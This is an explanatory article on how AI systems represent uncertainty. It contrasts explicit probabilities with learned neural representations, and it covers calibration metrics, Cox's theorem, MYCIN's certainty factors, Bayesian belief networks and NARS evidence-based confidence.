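# Interpretable Quantities or Learned Representations: How AI Systems Should Represent Uncertainty

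## What it means for a system to represent uncertainty

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work from evidence that does not settle the question they are asked. A chest X-ray can fit two diseases, and a chatbot's user may ask about something its training text never covered. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build systems that represent how uncertain their conclusions are. One way is to store an interpretable quantity, a number whose meaning people can state independently of the system that uses it, such as a probability or a count of evidence. The other is to rely on a learned representation, a pattern of internal numbers that training has shaped and whose meaning nobody assigned in advance. Rule-based expert systems mostly used interpretable quantities. Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, use learned representations, although many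 of them also output numbers that look like probabilities.

In a paper on whether machines can be uncertain, the philosopher Luis Rosa illustrates the difference with a program that diagnoses flu, modelled on the 1970s expert system MYCIN. In one version, the program receives formulas such as fever(a) and coughs(a), where *a* is a patient, and applies explicit rules to them. It then stores the pair ⟨flu(a), 0.9⟩, which consists of a sentence and its probability.

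The other version is a neural network. Each input unit takes the value 1 if the patient has a particular symptom and 0 if not. These values pass through layers of connections, each of which multiplies a signal by a weight, until an output unit for flu switches on or stays off. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct diagnosis and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network contains the information that fever, cough and headache together suggest flu, but no formula in it expresses this, and none of its thousands of weights stands for a probability.

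The rule-based program and the network may both print "flu" for the same patient. A doctor who wants to know how certain the diagnosis is can look up a number stored in the rule-based program. For the network, someone must first work out which internal numbers, if any, represent that certainty.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes uncertainty in a system from uncertainty in its data. Suppose people label product reviews as sincere or sarcastic and disagree about the ones containing "Thanks a lot". A network trained on those labels may still classify such a review flatly as sincere, even though the data leave the answer uncertain.

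A system can itself be uncertain either by degree or by holding an open question. The pair ⟨flu(a), 0.9⟩ expresses a degree, and so does a ranking that records flu as more probable than pneumonia without attaching a number to either. To hold an open question, a program can search its knowledge for a proof of flu(a) or of its negation, find neither, and store the question, written ?flu(a). It needs no machinery for probabilities to do this. Rosa argues that open questions do not reduce to degrees of confidence, giving the example of a pupil who knows that there are eight planets but has not yet learned which they are. She can wonder which is the largest without having any candidate to assign a probability to. This is a limit on probabilities, which need a list of possibilities to range over.

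Uncertainty can also be explicit or implicit. Suppose a program has stored a probability of 0.9 for one sentence and 0.8 for another, and treats the two as independent. It can calculate the probability of their conjunction, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, without any new information. Rosa calls the program implicitly uncertain about the conjunction before it does this calculation and explicitly uncertain afterwards.

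The last distinction, which applies to neural networks, is between uncertainty represented in a single output and uncertainty spread over the whole network. An animal classifier whose output layer is ⟨0.2, 0.1, …⟩ represents uncertainty in the first way, giving 20% to "bear", 10% to "zebra" and so on. To illustrate the second, Rosa imagines a half-trained classifier that outputs "mammal" for some bears and, for others, neither "mammal" nor "not a mammal". The network is uncertain whether all bears are mammals, but that uncertainty lies in how all its weights are set, not in any single number. This kind of uncertainty requires an output unit that can take a third value, such as 0.5, because a unit limited to 1 and 0 would classify every animal as either a mammal or not a mammal.

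These categories don't correspond to the difference between the two flu programs, since a symbolic program can be uncertain without using any number and a network can output a number for every disease on a list. Rosa also requires the state to have the effects of uncertainty within the system. Even without that requirement, a decimal between 0 and 1 is very little evidence of what a system represents.

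### Probability, prior and posterior

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) contrasts it with confidence, a looser term for any number that tends to rise as a prediction becomes more likely to be correct. The meaning of a confidence value depends on how the system computes it. By that standard, a network output of 0.9 is a probability only if it means that the prediction has a 90% chance of being right.

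Probabilities come with a rule for changing them when evidence arrives. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a coronavirus test that is right 80% of the time, for infected and healthy people alike, in a population where one person in 1,000 has the virus. Among 10,000 people, ten have the virus, and eight of them test positive. Of the 9,990 who don't have it, 1,998 also test positive. The posterior probability that someone who tests positive has the virus is therefore 8 in 2,006, or about 0.4%.

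The same calculation is easier with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For this test it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 1 to 999 become 4 to 999. In a clinic where one patient in five carries the virus, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the same positive result raises them to 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. To get from prior odds of 1 to 4 to the 0.9 of the flu example, a program would need evidence 36 times as probable with the virus as without it.

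### Hidden states and probes

A neural network has a hidden state, which is the set of internal numbers, or activations, that it holds while it processes an input. Nothing in the network has to correspond to a prior or a likelihood ratio. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every word or word fragment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to interpret these numbers. Individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept often corresponds to a direction across many units, so a search for a single "flu neuron" is likely to fail.

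Researchers commonly use a probe instead, a small model they train to predict a property from the hidden state. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction. For the flu network, one could record h for a few thousand patients with known laboratory results and fit W and b to those results. If the probe then does well on new patients, the hidden state contains information about who has flu. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses the information, since it may have no effect on later layers. A complicated enough probe may also learn to compute the property from incidental patterns, so they recommend simple probes.

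### Scoring a measure of confidence

One can compare a confidence score with what turns out to be true, whatever the score's source. Suppose a system answers ten questions, gives each answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets six right.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system states and how often its statements prove true, so it can only be checked over many forecasts. Here the system stated 80% confidence but got 60% of its answers right, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten answers are weak evidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated system would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

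When scores vary, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. With every answer at 0.8, only one bin is occupied, and the ECE is that bin's gap, 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The six right answers contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the four wrong ones (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.28. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when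 p = q.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The six right and four wrong answers here make 24 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

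Now keep the same ten answers and change only the scores.

| Scores attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six right, 0.65 for the four wrong | 0.32 | 0.175 | 1 |

The middle row is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in deciding which answers to trust. In the bottom row the ranking is flawless, yet the calibration error is the worst of the three, because answers that were always wrong carried a score of 0.65. (That figure also depends on the bins. Put all ten answers into one wide bin and the ECE falls to 0.20, with nothing about the system changed.)

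Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Someone with enough past cases can therefore turn a well-ranked but miscalibrated score into a usable probability, but no such rescaling can fix a score that ranks badly. Grimbly found that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities seven language models gave their answers had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 across 16 African languages. Part of that gap may be because the questions were harder for the models in those languages. Even so, a model that had to keep to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration reduced the calibration error but did not change that share.

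With language models, researchers must also choose which number to score. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common techniques: prompting the model for a percentage, asking it the same question a hundred times and counting how often the answers agree, and reading off the probability it assigns to the word "True" after a statement. Some of these numbers are more natural to treat as probabilities than others. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, judged percentages and agreement rates by AUROC alone, on the grounds that the percentages are often on the wrong scale and the agreement rates are coarse.

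Good calibration would not prove that a number reflects the model's own degree of belief, if the model has one. Keeling and Street cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues' observation that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what the model represents, though it may not matter much to a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

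### Grounding and generalisation

Grounding is what makes an internal number or symbol stand for a particular thing in the world. Grounding is an old problem for symbolic programs. If flu(a) is replaced with g17(a) throughout the rule-based program, every calculation comes out the same, so the calculations alone cannot make the symbol stand for influenza. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that an analogous problem arises for the lists of numbers inside language models. They distinguish five notions of grounding and treat referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it stands for, as central.

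The problem takes a different form in each of the two flu programs. The designers can specify that the stored 0.9 is correct if nine in ten of the patients who receive it have flu, but they still have to connect the symbol to actual patients. The network's weights were learned from actual patient records, but nobody has specified what any of them represents. If the records label every feverish patient as a flu case, the weights may end up tracking fever instead of flu.

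A system generalises when it works correctly on cases, tasks or conditions that were not in its training and that its designers did not foresee. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the risk with a model trained on one stretch of a sine curve. Outside that stretch its predictions are wrong, though its reported uncertainty widens, as it should. But uncertainty does not always increase on unfamiliar inputs. When he gives pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, its uncertainty about some of them is very low.

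If flu becomes rare in summer, the maintainer of a flu program built on priors and likelihood ratios can lower the prior and leave the rest alone. A network trained on winter patients encodes the winter rate across many weights, so there is no single number to lower. But if a new strain causes a symptom the designers didn't list, the first program has no term for it, whereas a network that takes the whole clinical note as input might respond to it, rightly or wrongly.

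Researchers disagree about how to build such systems. Some would have a system store and compute its uncertainty as quantities with a fixed meaning, mainly probabilities. Others would let training shape whatever internal states serve the task, without assigning them meanings in advance. A third group would leave the inner workings to training but require the system to report a number whose meaning people can state and check.

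## The case for probabilities with a fixed meaning

In the early 1980s many AI researchers thought probability was the wrong tool for representing uncertainty. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls hearing when he joined Stanford's AI programme that MYCIN's certainty factors were better. Within about six years much of the field had changed its mind, partly because of a mathematical argument that any sensible numerical measure of belief must behave like probability, and partly because of what people found when they looked closely at the alternatives, particularly MYCIN.

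### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules degrees of belief would have to follow, without referring to frequencies or games of chance. In Heckerman's presentation, the argument needs three properties. First, a degree of belief is a single real number. Second, belief in "x and y" depends only on belief in y and on belief in x supposing that y is true. Third, belief in "not x" depends only on belief in x. The functions that describe these dependencies must also be continuous and always move in one direction as their inputs grow.

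Most of the work comes from the property about "and". Write b(x | y) for the belief in x given y, and g for the function that does the combining, so that b(x and y) = g(b(x | y), b(y)). Now take three statements: a patient has flu, has a fever and will miss work. One can build up the belief in all three by joining the first two statements and then adding the third, or by starting from the other end, and both routes must arrive at the same number. So g(u, g(v, w)) = g(g(u, v), w). The mathematician János Aczél proved that any continuous, increasing function with this property is ordinary addition on a suitable scale, in the way that multiplication becomes addition on a slide rule. On another scale it is multiplication, which gives

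b(x and y) = b(x | y) × b(y)

The property about "not" then leads to b(not x) = 1 − b(x). These are the product and sum rules of probability, and Bayes' rule follows from the product rule.

The theorem leaves the choice of scale open. A program could store odds, or logarithms of odds, and still satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because those numbers can be converted into probabilities and back. But a designer whose numbers don't correspond to probabilities on any scale has to give up at least one of the assumptions.

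### The disputed assumptions

Critics have disputed all of the requirements. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, sets out a version of the argument with five requirements and names a critic of each.

If a single real number represents each belief, any two beliefs are comparable, but people often have no view on which of two unrelated things is more probable. Glenn Shafer rejects the single-number assumption, along with the ones about "and" and "not". His theory of evidence allows a system to give little support to both a statement and its negation. Other designers store a second number for the amount of evidence. Cheeseman (1985) replies to such worries in *In Defense of Probability* with the example of a die. Someone about to throw a normal die should give a six a probability of 1/6, and so should someone who knows that the die is loaded but not which way.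 They differ in how much they expect further throws to change that number, and a probability distribution over the probability can express the difference. This answers the charge that probability cannot represent ignorance, though the system then stores more than one number.

Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem presupposes classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Van Horn doesn't contest this and restricts the claim to extensions of classical logic.

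Joseph Halpern's objection is more technical, and I think it did the theorem more harm. The argument from three statements establishes g(u, g(v, w)) = g(g(u, v), w) only for values that some actual chain of statements takes. To extend the equation to all values, the proof needs statements whose degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every possible triple, and a finite system doesn't have enough of them. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in 1999) constructs a system with 12 basic possibilities in which belief in "not x" is exactly 1 minus belief in x and the combining function is smooth. Its numbers differ from probabilities by a tiny amount δ in a few places. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 if the first two are combined first, but (3 − δ)/19 if the last two are. No change of scale turns such beliefs into probabilities. Yet the system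 never gives two answers to one question, because no single chain of statements in it has those three values.

Paul Snow replied that Cox had openly assumed the equation for all values. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepts the correction but thinks it makes matters worse, because a smooth function that satisfies the equation everywhere is already multiplication on a different scale. Another repair is to add statements about tosses of a fair coin until the values are dense enough, which seems a modest demand because a program that can reason about flu should also handle "flu and heads". Halpern objects that this requires beliefs about events nobody cared about and still excludes a scale with only a few grades, such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely".

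Van Horn avoids the problem by not assuming that plausibilities are numbers. He requires that logically equivalent statements be equally plausible, that defining a new term or adding irrelevant information change nothing, and that a statement be less plausible than anything it implies, unless each implies the other. From these requirements he derives both the laws of probability for finite problems and the probabilities themselves. The probability of A given a premise is the fraction of truth assignments satisfying the premise that also make A true. If the premise is only that a patient has flu, a cold or both, three combinations are possible and two include flu, so the probability of flu is 2/3. No doctor would use that figure, and a realistic one requires writing the relevant medical knowledge into the premise. Van Horn leaves open whether all such knowledge can take that form.

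*The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (Davis, 2013) raises a more practical doubt. Theorems of this kind prove that some probabilistic model exists for a rational reasoner, but not that a useful one does. This seems right to me. Cox's theorem is a good reason to make a system's numbers follow the rules of probability, if the system uses one number per belief and has to answer questions about arbitrary combinations of beliefs. But the theorem doesn't help find the numbers, and a program can follow those rules even if all its probabilities are wrong.

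### Cheeseman's defence

Cheeseman wrote for an audience that had mostly abandoned probability. He concluded that certainty factors, fuzzy logic, Shafer's theory and other alternatives were unnecessary, since "probability is all that is needed". His argument depends on defining a probability as a measure of someone's belief in a proposition given particular evidence, rather than as a frequency. Under this definition, two people with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same diagnosis without either being wrong.

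Many of the standard objections are weaker under this definition. One was that probability needs vast amounts of data, because hardly any earlier patients will have had exactly this combination of symptoms. Cheeseman answers that one can fill the gaps with an explicit assumption. The usual one is conditional independence, which means that if one already knows whether the patient has the disease, one symptom gives no further information about another. More generally, he recommends the maximum entropy distribution, which spreads belief as evenly as the known facts allow. Later observations that don't fit are a sign of missing information.

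"As evenly as possible" can be ambiguous, as Cheeseman's own example shows. Suppose a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, which he treats as roughly diamond-shaped. If equal areas are equally probable, the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than a northern one. If the ship then receives an order to sail to a particular latitude, and interference scrambles which one, it makes sense to give each latitude equal probability. The ship is now less likely, per square mile, to be near the equator. He concludes that there is no substitute for analysing each problem carefully. I take this as a concession that the calculus won't produce a prior by itself.

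He also considers replacing the numbers with a ranking, which is enough for someone who must pick one of the options. But the most probable diagnosis may still be very improbable, and a doctor who could order another test instead of treating needs to know that.

### Pearl's two kinds of system

Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, distinguishes extensional from intensional reasoning systems by what their numbers mean. An extensional system treats uncertainty as a generalised truth value. It gives each formula a number and calculates the number for a compound formula from the numbers of its parts. An intensional system assigns uncertainty to sets of possible states of the world, so the probability of "flu and fever" is the total probability of the states in which the patient has both. The separate probabilities of flu and fever don't determine this total. If each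 is 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Extensional systems need little computation and are easy to extend, because each rule works on its own. Logical rules work this way. Given "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet", we can conclude that two lines don't meet however we learned that they are parallel (Pearl's principle of detachment) and whatever else we know (the principle of locality).

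Uncertain rules break both principles. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The rule that an alarm suggests a burglary works until the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be more confident that the alarm rang and less confident that there was a burglary. But under the rule, anything that makes him more confident about the alarm also makes him more confident about a burglary. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't solve the problem, because if nobody had phoned, the earthquake would have had no bearing on whether there was a burglary. The only accurate solution using such rules is to write a separate one for every combination of observations.

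### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, which diagnosed meningitis and blood infections, was the best-known extensional system. It had about 500 rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis", and nearly all of them carried a certainty factor between −1 and 1. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan intended the factor to measure how much the evidence changed belief in the hypothesis. In slightly simplified form, their definition for supporting evidence was

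CF = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

This is the fraction of the doubt about H that the evidence removes. (For evidence against H, the divisor is P(H).) When two rules with factors x and y supported the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy, as if the second piece of evidence removed its fraction of the doubt the first had left.

The definition of a certainty factor and the rule for combining certainty factors don't agree. Suppose a patient's prior probability of flu is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A fever has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and a cough has one of 2, and the two are independent both among people with flu and among people without it. The fever alone raises the probability to 0.217, a certainty factor of 0.13. The cough alone raises it to 0.182, a factor of 0.09. The rule combines these factors to 0.21. But fever and cough together have a likelihood ratio of 5, which makes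 the posterior odds 5 to 9 and the probability 0.357. Under the definition, that probability corresponds to a factor of 0.29. Converted back into a probability, the rule's result is about seven percentage points too low.

The original definition of certainty factors has a further problem. When evidence conflicts, the result depends on the order in which the evidence is applied, but a diagnosis shouldn't depend on which test result a doctor enters first. With a prior of 0.4, applying a factor of 0.7 and then one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while the opposite order gives 0.76. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) uses this problem to argue for a new definition.

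In practice, the rule writers didn't follow the definition closely. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, admit that most factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, a rule about burn patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean either a fairly exact 20% increase in probability or a link the rule writer was only 20% certain of. In 1976 emails that Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint, Bill Clancey objects that nobody on the team was sure how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins worries instead that if they defined the numbers rigorously, doctors elsewhere would start to disagree with them.

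### Heckerman's repair

Heckerman kept the combining rule and changed the definition. If L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence and is greater than 1, let the factor be

CF = (L − 1) / L

If a certainty factor (CF) is defined as 1 − 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio, then 1 − CF is 1/L. MYCIN combines two factors x and y into x + y − xy. Since 1 − (x + y − xy) = (1 − x)(1 − y), this rule multiplies likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule does for independent evidence. In the flu example, the fever has a factor of 0.6 and the cough 0.5. They combine to 0.8, which corresponds to the correct likelihood ratio of 5.

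A factor of 0.8 has an exact meaning under this definition, but it doesn't mean an 80% chance of flu. It raises a prior of 0.1 to a posterior of 0.36, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.83. According to Heckerman, MYCIN's experts had treated the factors they supplied roughly as posterior probabilities. He later proved, in a result much like Cox's but for changes in belief, that the only measures with the properties MYCIN's designers had asked for are rescaled likelihood ratios.

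The repair works only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation, and the network of rules is a tree, so that no evidence reaches a conclusion by two routes. Heckerman thought practical applications rarely met these conditions. MYCIN's designers had turned to certainty factors partly to avoid the independence assumptions in earlier probabilistic programs, but certainty factors turned out to require stronger ones.

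With three or more competing hypotheses, for instance, the first condition is almost impossible to satisfy. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) illustrates this with three jars. One holds a black and a white jelly bean, another holds two white ones, and the third holds two black ones. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. If the first bean is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at 1/3, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a factor of 0. If a white bean has already been drawn, a black bean proves that the jar is the mixed one, so the factor should be 1, but MYCIN allows only one factor for the rule.

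A more common failure involves repeated evidence. Suppose the nurse's note and the referral letter both mention a fever, based on the same thermometer reading. The second mention adds nothing, so the probability of flu should stay at 0.22. But the rule combines 0.6 with 0.6 to get 0.84, a likelihood ratio of 6.25, and raises the probability to 0.41. A third copy would raise it to 0.63. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, where radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths might all go back to one telephone interview. The rule would give the same result if the three reports were independent.

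### How precise the numbers had to be

Despite all this, MYCIN performed as well as specialists in infectious disease. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact factors mattered by rounding them. MYCIN stored factors on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They divided this scale into fewer and fewer intervals, moved every rule's factor to the nearest boundary, and reran ten meningitis cases. With five intervals, for example, only 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 remained. Buchanan and Shortliffe give the results:

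| Intervals on the scale | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Cases (of 10) with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when each supporting factor could only be 0, 500 or 1,000, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. This is decent evidence that an expert system can work with rough numbers and doesn't need precise probabilities for every rule. But there were only ten cases, and the task made errors in the numbers less likely to matter. One drug often works against many organisms, MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the combining formula had little effect. Buchanan and Shortliffe say there would have been reason for doubt if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis. The experiment also changed only the sizes of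 the factors, so it didn't test what happens when evidence is double-counted.

### Belief networks

Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, dealt with the dependence problem directly. The designer draws a node for each uncertain variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, usually from cause to effect. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A missing arrow represents a claim of conditional independence. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table, and every other probability follows from those products. This makes the network an intensional system in Pearl's sense. Some critics argue, however, that its connection to actual alarms and burglars depends largely on the labels people put on the nodes.

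Mr Holmes's network has arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Heckerman supplies probabilities for it, including 1 in 10,000 for a burglary. With these, the two phone calls raise the probability of a burglary to about 16 in 10,000 and that of the alarm to 17%. The newscast then raises the probability of the alarm to 73% and lowers that of a burglary to about 6 in 10,000, without anyone having to write a rule relating earthquakes to burglaries. Without the phone calls, the newscast would not have changed the probability of a burglary.

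Repeated reports are just as easy to handle. The designer adds a node for the telephone interview, with arrows from it to the radio, television and newspaper reports. Once the interview is known, further reports of it no longer raise the probability of the deaths.

This approach requires more numbers and more computation. A full table for six yes-or-no variables has 63 independent entries. The Holmes network needs only 12 because it leaves out some of the possible arrows. The saving shrinks as arrows are added, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries unless the designer makes further assumptions. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that networks are more demanding than simple rules, but argue that rules capturing the same dependencies would usually be at least as demanding. In their example, Mr Holmes realises that it is April Fools' Day. To include this in the network, he must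 reassess only the table for the phone call and supply a probability for the new node, whereas the rule-based version needs twice as many rules as before.

Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease from tissue slides, shows how much effort a real application can take. The planned version covered more than 60 diseases and 100 features. Even if every feature had been independent of the others given the disease, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani would have had to assess almost ten thousand probabilities, and Heckerman also wanted to include dependencies. Heckerman spent a year devising shortcuts. One let Nathwani group diseases that a feature didn't help to tell apart and give a single set of probabilities for the whole group. Heckerman reports that the finished system's diagnoses were accurate, though he was one of its builders and co-founded a company to sell systems like it. An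 earlier version assumed independence, which its builders knew was false, and by his account it worked well too. Both versions used a fixed list of diseases, so they could never assign any probability to a disease missing from it.

Shortliffe also came to favor belief networks. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, recommends them as a promising practical basis for expert systems. Algorithms that exploit a network's missing arrows can make exact calculation fast, but for some networks it remains infeasible, and the program can report only an estimate of the probability its model defines.

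## Quantities that also state how much evidence there is

A belief network stores a probability of 0.75 in the same form whether it comes from the records of 400 patients or from a doctor's guess. The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If three of the first four patients with a given pattern of symptoms had flu, a fifth patient without flu should lower the estimate considerably, but if 300 of the first 400 had flu, one more patient should hardly change it. Critics of probability concluded that a system needs at least two numbers for each belief, one for which way the evidence points and one for how much of it there is.

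### A distribution over probabilities

Cheeseman answered, using the loaded die, that a distribution over the possible probabilities can hold the missing information. Suppose a program starts by treating every flu rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After three flu cases in four patients, Bayes' rule gives a distribution with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. After 300 cases in 400 patients, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02. One more patient without flu lowers the first mean by 0.095 and the second by 0.002.

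It is less clear what the probability of a probability could mean, since nobody can observe a probability. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, written in the 1980s), treats it as shorthand for uncertainty about contingencies that could change the probability. For example, a coin from someone's pocket and a coin made by a crooked gambler might both have a 0.5 probability of heads. But the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.6, and a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.4. Learning which is true could change the 0.5, and the variance across the three cases, 0.002, measures how uncertain the 0.5 was. The pocket coin is so unlikely to be loaded that its variance is almost zero. The model that produces the probability therefore already contains the information about how certain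 it is. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) makes the more general point that an ordinary joint distribution can always replace the second-order one.

But the spread depends on which events count as contingencies. If a hidden bell rings only when the coin lands heads, hearing it would move the probability of heads to 1, but the bell doesn't make anyone less sure of a fair coin's 0.5. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and looks mainly at its direct causes. But if a model included the exact speed and angle of the toss, the confidence in 0.5 would be zero, because those details would settle the result. Two designers can agree on every probability and still report different degrees of confidence because they drew the arrows in their networks differently.

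### NARS

Pei Wang prefers to count evidence. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a general reasoning program for settings where knowledge and computing time always fall short. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives each statement a frequency f and a confidence c. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w is all the evidence, positive and negative, then

f = w+ / w

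c = w / (w + k)

The "near future" ends when k more units of evidence have arrived, where k is a constant set to 1 by default. Confidence is the current evidence divided by the total evidence at that point. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it.

The same information can take the form of an interval from w+ / (w + k) to (w+ + k) / (w + k). These are the frequencies that would result if the next k units were all negative or all positive. For choices, NARS shrinks f towards one half to get an expectation, e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2, which is also the midpoint of the interval. With k = 1:

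| Positive cases | f | c | Interval | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.748 to 0.751 | 0.749 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 |

The interval for three cases in four, 0.60 to 0.80, is the range the frequency will be in after one more patient. After two more it could be 0.50. The interval does not mean that the true flu rate lies in that range. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a page of notes for Wang's course, warns that high confidence makes a frequency harder to change but doesn't bring it closer to the true probability.

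The bottom row shows how much k matters. A program that bets on the statement with the higher expectation would choose the one with a single success over the one with 300 successes in 400, by a narrow margin. With k = 2 it would choose the other, because the expectations become 0.67 and 0.75. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and says that it has no best value, so a reader must know k to interpret a confidence of 0.80 exactly.

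NARS combines judgments that rest on separate evidence by adding their counts. Suppose one clinic has seen four patients with the symptoms, three of whom had flu, and another has seen ten, nine of whom had flu. Their judgments are ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ and ⟨0.90, 0.91⟩. A program that stored only these pairs can recover the counts, since w = kc / (1 − c), and pool them into 12 out of 14, or ⟨0.86, 0.93⟩, which has a higher confidence than either clinic's judgment even though their frequencies differ.

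If the clinics shared patients, pooling would repeat MYCIN's double-counting error. When NARS detects an overlap, it keeps the judgment with the higher confidence and ignores the other. This avoids double counting but can waste evidence. If one patient appears in both sets, NARS discards three good cases.

These counts are often not literal. A confidence of 0.9 means the system believes a statement as firmly as if it had made nine ideal observations, whether or not it has made any. Shared properties count as evidence alongside shared instances. For "whales are fish", living in water would be positive evidence and the lack of gills negative evidence, so f isn't just the proportion of whales that are fish.

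NARS also has rules for drawing conclusions. From one patient who has both flu and a rash, it can infer that flu patients have rashes, but with a confidence of at most 0.5, the value for a single observation. Each rule calculates the pair for the conclusion from the pairs for the premises, which makes NARS an extensional system in Pearl's sense. Wang accepts that NARS's beliefs don't have to fit a single probability distribution, because each is based on its own evidence.

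Even so, some of the numbers match Bayesian ones. With k = 2, the expectation for three cases in four is 0.67, the same as the mean that the uniform prior gave. Wang also notes that the interval matches one from Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which uses upper and lower betting rates. But he rejects the idea that the numbers estimate a true probability. He argues that an open system can't know whether a frequency will ever converge, and that if a second-order probability is itself an estimate, it needs a third-order one, and so on. Confidence avoids this regress because its current value determines how much a given amount of new evidence will change it. After k more units of evidence, c becomes 1 / (2 − c), so 0.80 becomes 0.83.

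He also objects that second-order probabilities don't allow a system to merge conflicting judgments. This objection is less convincing, because a Bayesian who keeps the counts behind two distributions can add them in the same way and apply the prior once. The remaining disagreement is about whether to assume a stable rate. That assumption is reasonable for a coin but doubtful for flu, whose rate changes with the season. However, pooling old and new cases into one frequency doesn't handle a changing rate well either.

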